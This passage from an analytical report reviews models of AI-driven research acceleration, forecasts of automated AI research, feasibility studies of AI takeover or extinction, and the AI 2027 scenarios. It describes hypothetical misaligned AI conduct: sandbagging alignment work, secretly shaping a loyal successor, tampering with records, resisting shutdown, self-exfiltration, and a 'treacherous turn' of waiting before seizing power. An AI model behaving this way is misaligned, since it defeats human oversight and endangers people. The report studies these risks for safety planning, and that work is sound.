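The basic equation treats research as a single kind of work. Suppose instead that researchers spend half their time writing code and half running experiments, and that extra code can't make up for missing experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Even if coding becomes instant, output only doubles, because the experiments still take as long as before.

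This ceiling depends on how much work AI can't speed up and how far other work can substitute for it. Economists measure the second factor with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, no substitution is possible. Between zero and one, there is still a ceiling, but it can be very high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the ceiling when AI labour is unlimited as (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)), where s is the share of tasks that only humans can do. The last column uses σ = 0.61, from the paper's calibration.

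| Share of research tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up with no substitution | Maximum speed-up with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

Even if the weakest link limits growth, this may offer little reassurance if AI keeps taking over the links. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates all research, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

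Running AI researchers also has to take little enough compute. Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. The tasks that only humans can do limit the benefit of efficiency gains alone, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks. The basic equation does not capture this distinction because it treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

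An explosion requires a return above 1 for both capability and efficiency progress. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The 49% figure therefore mainly reflects outsiders' uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress.

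Other economists have found that bottlenecks don't always prevent explosive growth in models that include the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume that progress in one field helps research in others and that higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the mathematics gives infinite output at that point. Even if the infinity isn't taken literally, the equations allow very rapid growth.

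The strongest argument for a lasting bottleneck is that researchers need computing power for experiments, a need that Tadepalli's model leaves out. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that the strength of this bottleneck depends on how large useful experiments have to be. If researchers must test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is roughly zero, so extra labour achieves little without proportionally more chips. More efficient software wouldn't remove this limit, because developers would use it to train larger models, which would require larger experiments. But developers already predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, and AI researchers might get better at it. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has the data to settle the question.

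### Work that takes time

Some research steps have to happen in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try something, see what happens and try again. Standard models leave this out, so in them enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since each copy can start with the same knowledge. But at present they also tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

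The rate of progress therefore depends partly on how quickly researchers find ways to divide up the work. If those methods improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or automation produces a single, lasting increase in the growth rate.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. This works only because the length of each cycle shrinks towards zero. Ord proves that if cycles can't get shorter than some minimum length, growth can't become infinite in finite time,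 however much each cycle adds.

The remaining growth could still be enormous. If each cycle took a month and doubled capability, capability would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Real cycles vary widely in length. A developer can improve the software around a model in seconds or hours, but a large training run can take three months or more, and designing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. Ord thinks a plausible explosion would speed up while AI replaced human researchers, settle into fast but steady exponential growth, and then level off. In that case, "fast takeoff" would describe one period of growth, and its outcome would depend heavily on where growth began to level off.

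Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI helps most with tasks where the answer is easy to check, such as making code run faster. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, its speed can at most double. An acceleration that came mostly from easily checked tasks would end when they ran out, unless AI had by then learned to help with harder ones.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up

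In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra applied this kind of reasoning to evidence from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the pace of the company's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers must then be working much more than twice as fast.

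Capability depends on software and on the computing power used in training. Cotra assumes that this computing power kept growing at its old rate, so software had to account for all of the acceleration. Doubling overall progress would then require software to improve three times as fast if the two had previously contributed equally, or two and a half times as fast if software had contributed two thirds. Cotra allows for uncertainty about METR's figures and uses a range of two to three times.

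Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and can partly substitute for each other. She uses a Cobb-Douglas model, in which progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, so a twofold to threefold increase in progress requires four to nine times as much labour.

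Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Several months of faster progress would have used up the easier improvements sooner, so keeping up the doubled pace would take more labour than reaching it did. That brings the estimate to each researcher working roughly ten times as fast, though Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. This would help much more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

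The match with the staff's own estimate is some support, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Direct measurements are still narrow. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either the newer Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random, to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study compares two AI models on a single task, so it can neither confirm nor refute a tenfold gain over working without AI.

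The assumption about experiments is the most doubtful. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to give them more computing power. Under Cotra's equal weights, a 2.5-fold rise in software progress requires 6.25 times as much labour if computing power stays on trend, but only 2.5 times as much if computing power also rises 2.5-fold above trend. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%.

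How well labour and experiments can substitute for each other matters even more. If they couldn't substitute at all, faster researchers alone wouldn't accelerate progress once experiments became the limit. An acceleration caused by AI itself would therefore be evidence against the most severe form of the computing bottleneck. An acceleration that depended on extra chips wouldn't provide that evidence, and it would be harder to sustain because a company can copy software but has to buy chips.

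Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But a tenfold labour speed-up doesn't by itself show that the acceleration will compound. If r is below 1, even a large boost to research fades as ideas get harder to find. The estimate is a good reason to take fast self-improvement seriously, but METR's evidence isn't enough to determine r. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative.

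### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project maintains a simulation that uses such assumptions to estimate when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simulation also estimates how much faster research will go as automation increases.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026), gives a simplified model that uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what surveys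 of Anthropic's staff suggested, it would arrive in November 2027.

The group's forecast dates moved closer during the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The dates moved mainly because AI had been completing longer coding tasks sooner than the three forecasters expected. By August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. The August version also accounted for the time needed to train a new model, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs.

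METR's report then surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming that companies don't deliberately slow down. AI reaches that milestone roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

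The group's new forecast draws on several methods, most of which give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Many of these methods extrapolate data from the same company over a short period, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent methods would. The group also reran the full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, which were at the edge of the original forecast. These gave a median of February 2027. The group hasn't worked out why the original model went wrong, and if the cause is something its assumptions leave out, selecting the runs that happened to match won't correct the error.

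METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate unsurprising. Still, the forecast gave a probability of under 4% to something that seems to have happened, which is a bad miss. Because the forecast predicted progress that was too slow, the error gives little support to critics who had accused the group of exaggerating the speed of AI progress.

### Why some forecasters still expect a longer wait

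In a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a broader milestone than the superhuman AI researcher forecast for 2027, so the two forecasts are closer than they appear. Both thought that either probability was high enough to demand a serious plan.

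The argument for a later date is that AI would still have much to learn after it became good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues, citing a 2025 essay by Erdil and two co-authors, raise the possibility that a shortage of good data will hold AI back. In mathematics and coding, a model can try thousands of answers, check automatically which ones work and learn from the results. In biology, testing each answer may require a slow and expensive experiment, and many jobs have no clear test of success. The feedback that produces rapid gains in mathematics and coding might therefore do little to improve AI at other work.

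Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could become extraordinarily good at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at running a business or a laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, although it could lead to a broad one, for example if AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

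Money and politics could also slow AI progress. Companies' spending on chips can't grow faster than the economy forever, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These limits matter most if the software loop needs a steady supply of new chips. If r is comfortably above 1 without new chips, cancelling a data centre would have little effect on an explosion already under way elsewhere.

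The economists' models support Erdil's wide range of dates better than they support any particular median. A few tasks that are hard to automate could delay full automation for decades if the elasticity is near zero, but might delay it only briefly if the elasticity is 0.61 and automation is rapid. Steady progress on recent benchmarks is consistent with both possibilities, because a bottleneck may have little visible effect until AI does most of the other work.

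### From faster progress to power

The variable A in these equations stands for software quality, and often just for how cheaply a company can run AI researchers. The equations don't specify how much control over events a given value of A would bring. Some measures of capability can become infinite without anything very dramatic happening. METR's time horizon, for example, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

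Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between AI and technology in general. AI that was superhuman at everything might still not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. A fast takeoff in software could therefore come years before a comparable change in factories or weapons.

Faster progress can still affect the balance of power by making a lead larger. If AI improved at ten times today's pace, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth more than three years of progress at today's pace. Some defences also can't speed up as much as the threats. For example, AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

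In the invented six-step chain, someone more confident that superintelligence was coming might raise the probability of the first step from 80% to 95%, which would raise the total from 26% to 31%. Assuming near-omnipotence instead raised the total to 51%. A fast takeoff could also raise the total by making it harder for institutions and rivals to stop a system. The size of that effect depends on what the system could reach and who was trying to stop it, and none of these models includes either factor.

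## Feasibility studies of AI overpowering or destroying humanity

A few studies consider what an AI system could reach and who would try to stop it, which the growth models leave out. They mostly assume an AI that wants to destroy or overpower humanity and examine what it would need to succeed.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors didn't count.

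The team first considered what would happen if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear powers. People are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, whether governments gave it a role in launch decisions, it deceived the people making those decisions, or it took control of the weapons itself.

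Engineered pandemics came closer to being able to cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If 4,000 survivors were enough, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team thought engineered diseases could probably be almost that lethal among the people they reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. The team couldn't determine whether engineered pandemics were a likely extinction risk and didn't rule it out.

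The third case was deliberate heating of the climate. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and an amount weighing less than the world's annual plastic production could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

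The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The last, the ability to keep running without people, is the hardest to get from intelligence alone. If the people who run power stations and data centres died early, the AI would probably shut down while some humans were still alive.

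One convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis, but finding none in three cases doesn't prove it, because an AI might use some other method. The team also noted that an attacker could combine methods, so each would have to do less, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

RAND's claim that extinction requires an actor who intends it applies only to the three cases it examined. In MIRI's scenario, an AI could cause extinction without intending to, because its industry grows until waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable. This scenario assumes that the AI already runs an enormous industry and that no one stops it.

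### Whether loss of control comes first

Critics of the study reply that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. On this view, an AI would only have to show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, so isolated communities would no longer be much of an obstacle.

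The critics are right that RAND tested something harder than an AI would need to do at first. An AI taking their route would also have less need to operate without people, since a population that has surrendered can keep the power stations running. But Germany had already invaded when it bombed Rotterdam, and the Dutch had good reason to believe that it could destroy more cities. The 0.01% figure shows how few people a conqueror may have to kill once it has overwhelming force, but the dispute is about how an AI would get that force. The critics suggest hacking, hiring people and manipulating public opinion, but they don't work out what any of these would require, whereas RAND did so for its three cases.

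An AI has unlimited time only if its control lasts. The German occupation of the Netherlands, for example, ended after five years. If an AI's control had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 13% chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰). Assuming that its control could never break down comes close to assuming near-omnipotence, so the reply does partly assume what sceptics deny.

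Loss of control still seems a better threshold to study than immediate extinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to improve greatly before people could lose control of it. It would need to plan on its own over long periods, conceal what it does, evade human supervision, get into real-world systems and keep people from switching it off. This list overlaps with RAND's requirements for access and deception but doesn't include surviving without human maintainers.

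### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued in his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a takeover wouldn't require superintelligence. The post considers AI systems that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely can do. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and he sets aside whether AI would try to do so.

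Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, and the argument relies on this difference. Karnofsky took rough figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

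The number of copies depends on the ratio between the two amounts of computing power. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky expects the number to grow quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

The copies would start on computers that a company owns and can switch off, so their numbers alone wouldn't give them power. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks such a large population would probably find computers that people couldn't easily shut down, for example with the help of human allies. He also expects people to give AI systems access by using them throughout the economy and perhaps in the armed forces. Limiting the number of AI systems might not help, since a single one that escaped could use the world's spare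 computing power to copy itself. The argument therefore depends heavily on how secure large data centres are.

Karnofsky also assumes the copies would work together. He says a balance of power between companies or countries wouldn't protect people if their AI systems sided with each other. But if three rival developers each ran 100 million copies and only one developer's copies rebelled, those copies would face 200 million others as well as humanity. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover might involve coordination between AI systems at different companies. He still thought people would be in great trouble if nearly all the systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

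In the same interview, Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for a hostile AI might be to behave perfectly and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn with very little secret preparation, which would leave less to detect. Waiting is also risky for the AI, since its developer might replace it with a model that has different goals.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object that the number of copies doesn't adequately measure what they can do. Useful work may require local information, special tools and permission to act. The copies may also make the same mistakes or coordinate badly. Defenders can also run copies. Karnofsky himself hopes that a few months of human-level AI could provide millions of person-years of work on making AI safer. His arithmetic is a strong argument that AI could be a serious opponent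 without being superhuman, but it doesn't show which side most of the copies would be on.

### Danger without advanced abilities

In *Set Sail For Fail?*, published on Nintil, José Luis Ricón also tries to avoid the most speculative parts of the standard argument. He assumes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that the AI can't improve itself much, and that it manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist. The AI's remaining advantages are speed, an excellent memory and superior planning. Ricón gives it an explicitly harmful goal and assumes that all safety work has failed, so the essay tests only whether such a system could be dangerous.

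Ricón imagines everyone at Google thinking 100 times faster, remembering whatever they like and sharing thoughts instantly. Google has more than 100,000 employees, so this group would do at least 10 million years' worth of thinking each year. The group would do about a thirtieth of the work in Karnofsky's example, but would have almost no trouble coordinating. Ricón thinks it would pose an existential risk if it had enough time.

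The essay sketches several ways such an AI might begin. In one, it runs a company through human employees who have never met the supposed founder and don't know that some of their colleagues are invented. The company builds robots, which eventually reduce the AI's need for people. Others involve attacks on military leaders or tampering with military equipment. None requires a scientific breakthrough, and most of the steps resemble things that criminals or governments have already done.

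The sketches are less convincing about how an AI would get from these beginnings to lasting control. Ricón says that without nanotechnology, an AI would need either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and he doubts that anyone could design good robots without trial and error and on-site experts. Employees might also notice that their factory was strangely productive. The AI would have little reason to start a deadly pandemic while it still depended on people, which fits RAND's finding about human maintainers.

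How dangerous an AI is also depends on its surroundings. Ricón points out that the same AI would be almost harmless in 17th-century London, because its opportunities come from a society that rents computers to strangers and does much of its business online. A large model can't run on most household devices, so securing a few big data centres would protect most of the computing power it could use. Carl Shulman, a researcher who reviewed a draft, objected that an AI might take over part of a data centre without the owners noticing. Others pointed out that developers might compress models to run on smaller machines.

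Because the odds depend on these conditions, Ricón argues that people should work on computer security, biosecurity and cooperation between the owners of large data centres, as well as on alignment. He is at least as optimistic about these measures as about making AI safe. Ivan Vendrov, another reviewer, compared this approach to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller motorway barriers. His objection is fair as a complaint about cost, though better defences would also help against human misuse.

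### What each outcome would require

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating evidence for a catastrophe as evidence for human extinction. They distinguish three existential outcomes: extinction, permanent disempowerment, and irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. The deaths of billions would not count as any of these if the survivors could recover and still govern themselves.

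They divide the total risk into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe, so 1 − Q is roughly the chance that humanity doesn't recover. The second part covers cases such as gradual disempowerment. The formula is an accounting rule, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers in it.

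The invented six-step chain from the start of the report illustrates this. With the first five steps at 80% each, there is a 33% chance that a hostile superintelligence gains power and nobody stops it. If that counts as the catastrophe, and a catastrophe has an 80% chance of causing permanent loss, the chance of permanent loss through catastrophe is 26%. Someone persuaded by RAND's argument about survivors might lower the chance that a catastrophe causes permanent loss to 5%, which would reduce the 26% to 1.6%. That would be reasonable only if the survivors could also regain control, because RAND's evidence concerns only extinction. Adding a 5% chance of disempowerment without a catastrophe would raise the total to 6.6%.

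Q can also be misleading by itself. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, with 9 percentage points from recoverable disasters and 1 from permanent ones. Q is then 90%. If better safeguards cut the recoverable risk to 1 point and the permanent risk to half a point, Q falls to 67%, even though the existential risk has halved.

The abilities an AI would need differ greatly between outcomes:

| Outcome | What would have to happen | What the AI might not need |
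|---|---|---|
| Mass death | A weapon, disease or system failure causes enormous harm | Goals of its own, if people misuse it |
| Irreversible collapse | Survivors also lose the means to rebuild, permanently | The ability to reach every survivor |
| Extinction | Everyone dies, including isolated groups | In RAND's cases, it needs all four capabilities |
| Disempowerment by force | AI systems work together, gain resources and keep power indefinitely | The ability to kill most people or operate without human workers |
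| Gradual disempowerment | People hand over decisions until they can't take them back | A plan or an attack |

Permanent disempowerment could therefore require less capability than extinction, even though both are existential catastrophes. Mass death might require less still, because a human attacker could supply the goal and much of the planning. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that a system could play a dangerous role without outperforming people at everything, but they don't claim that moderately capable AI could cause a permanent outcome or specify the level of capability that would make one possible.

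If the AI is assumed to be nearly omnipotent, these differences hardly matter, because it could bring about any outcome in the table. For a weaker AI, the outcome would depend on its goals, but also on robots, access to computers, cooperation between systems and how well people had prepared to recover.

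## Written scenarios and tabletop exercises

Someone who writes out an AI takeover as a story has to decide who builds the robots, who gives the AI access to computers, who notices something wrong and what that person does about it. Filling in these steps can expose assumptions that are hidden in a general argument. If the story includes dates and numbers, readers can later check them. But a story describes only one of very many possible courses of events, so it can't show how likely that one is.

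The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends scenarios for a more limited purpose, which is to prepare for possible futures without first agreeing how likely they are. It points out that defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan this way, and suggests that forecasts of advanced AI do the same by concentrating on plausible, high-stakes futures that nobody has prepared for.

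### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how superintelligence might arrive and what might follow. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, and started over many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would. A year later Agent-2 triples the pace, and China steals a copy. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

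Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty only on a narrow range of questions. It therefore cares about succeeding and about advancing AI, and treats its other rules as a nuisance. OpenBrain has it design its successor, which it secretly plans to make loyal to itself. It gets caught when the older Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to sabotage them. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China's leading project only two months behind.

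In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. The successor, Agent-5, wins the government's trust and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. Human workers help build its factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2030 the merged American and Chinese AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

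In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain blocks private communication between copies of Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and questions the copies separately, and they contradict one another. It shuts down Agent-4 and builds a weaker model that reasons in readable English. The President gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power so it can keep its lead.

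Humanity survives in this ending, but a few people gain enormous power. The 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, so even the more hopeful branch conflicts with the alignment-only assumption.

### Where the story could have turned out differently

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. When Agent-2 is new, only about 200 of the company's researchers and 50 officials know what it can do, and just ten of those researchers work on alignment. Britain has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment.

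In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, concludes that if events move this fast, a campaign or a new law will come too late, and safety will depend on a handful of insiders. He thought that making companies publish their safety arguments could raise the number of people examining them from tens to hundreds. A MIRI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in the institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, doubts that the secrecy would last. The researcher argues that companies have to release models to attract staff and investors, and that people love to talk about their successes.

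OpenBrain's lead also shapes the decision. Research is moving at 25 to 50 times the normal pace, so two months of it equals four to eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The main argument for continuing is that stopping would seem to mean giving up a lot of progress. OpenBrain's American rivals are about six months behind, so nobody outside has a model good enough to check Agent-4. Freely available models can't check it either, because Alexander puts them a year or two behind the leaders, which is about as long as the whole intelligence explosion takes.

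If nobody noticed the sabotage, there would be no vote, and the story would go straight to something like the race ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that Agent-4 might very plausibly escape detection, and that they don't know how hard a real company would look.

Once the committee meets, two members changing their minds would turn one ending into the other. If each of the ten members independently has a 55% chance of voting to continue, the committee reaches six votes about half the time. At 65%, it does so about three quarters of the time. Somewhat clearer evidence of sabotage, or somewhat less fear of China, could therefore change the odds of extinction a great deal.

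The AI in *AI 2027* is far from omnipotent at first. In December 2027 Agent-5 considers an open coup and decides against it, because people could probably still switch it off. It spends the next two years giving good advice, while people hand it money, factories and military authority. Most of its power comes from their decisions. It influences those decisions partly through skill at office politics, producing the evidence it knows will reassure the committee. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that removing superhuman persuasion wouldn't change the story much. He is more doubtful about how fast the AI automates industry. In the Second World War, Ford took three years after the government's request to have a factory making a bomber every hour, and *AI 2027* has superintelligence manage a comparable conversion in one year.

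### Giving the defenders the same technology

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions the scenario's final step, in which the AI kills everyone, rather than its dates. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside in factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

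Buterin estimated that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately that they were infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut it 18-fold. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so with all three measures each case would cause at most about one more, and outbreaks would tend to die out. The measures would do less for people whom an attacker exposed directly, and the attack in *AI 2027* starts with releases in many cities. Buterin, who doesn't claim that defenders would win cleanly, argues that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position.

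He makes a similar argument about hacking. Developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. If a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't produce secure code, he says, people should reconsider how powerful superintelligence is. He proposes countering persuasion by giving individuals their own AI to analyse what the persuader tells them.

The point about code is a good argument against assuming near-omnipotence, because a system that can do anything in attack ought to be able to do a lot in defence. But that defensive ability helps people only if some of the defending systems are on their side. Buterin acknowledges this, since his defences require local security forces that the hostile AI doesn't control, systems that it can't hack all at once, and a public that still wants to defend itself.

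Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the race ending contains no such ally. OpenBrain never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and its systems can obstruct any smaller company that might. He agreed that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack with enough preparation, but he feared that one six months behind would lose because the stronger AI would think of something it had missed. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of one another, although he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months.

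Tom Davidson of Forethought replied in the same discussion that a six-month gap seems fine when a takeover needs years of physical construction. The two also disagreed about whether a misaligned AI could fail to invent the defences that would stop it without anyone noticing. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their best ideas and treating any good one that the AI had missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo thought people would put such omissions down to ordinary differences of opinion.

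Kokotajlo conceded that a real takeover would probably be less clean than the story's, perhaps more like a messy war, and that if superintelligence arrived later, there would be more time to build defences. Buterin's objection therefore weakens the claim that a superintelligence could easily kill everyone whatever people did. It is a weaker objection to the scenario as written, in which people have already handed most of their defences to the AIs that betray them. The outcome depends heavily on whether an independent and nearly equal AI exists, which can't be inferred from a high estimate of the leading AI's abilities.

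### Closer rivals and an AI that resists

AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, changed the size of OpenBrain's lead in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). This version keeps the same dates, but two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down.

The close rivals give the government a second opinion. One rival's model tests Agent-4 and correctly concludes that it is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it points to the tester's most suspicious behaviour. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President orders a shutdown anyway, but Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Agent-4 later leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance.

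This variation is useful, but it can't isolate the effect of closer rivals because it changes the AI's behaviour along with the lead. It also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and the AI more persuasive.

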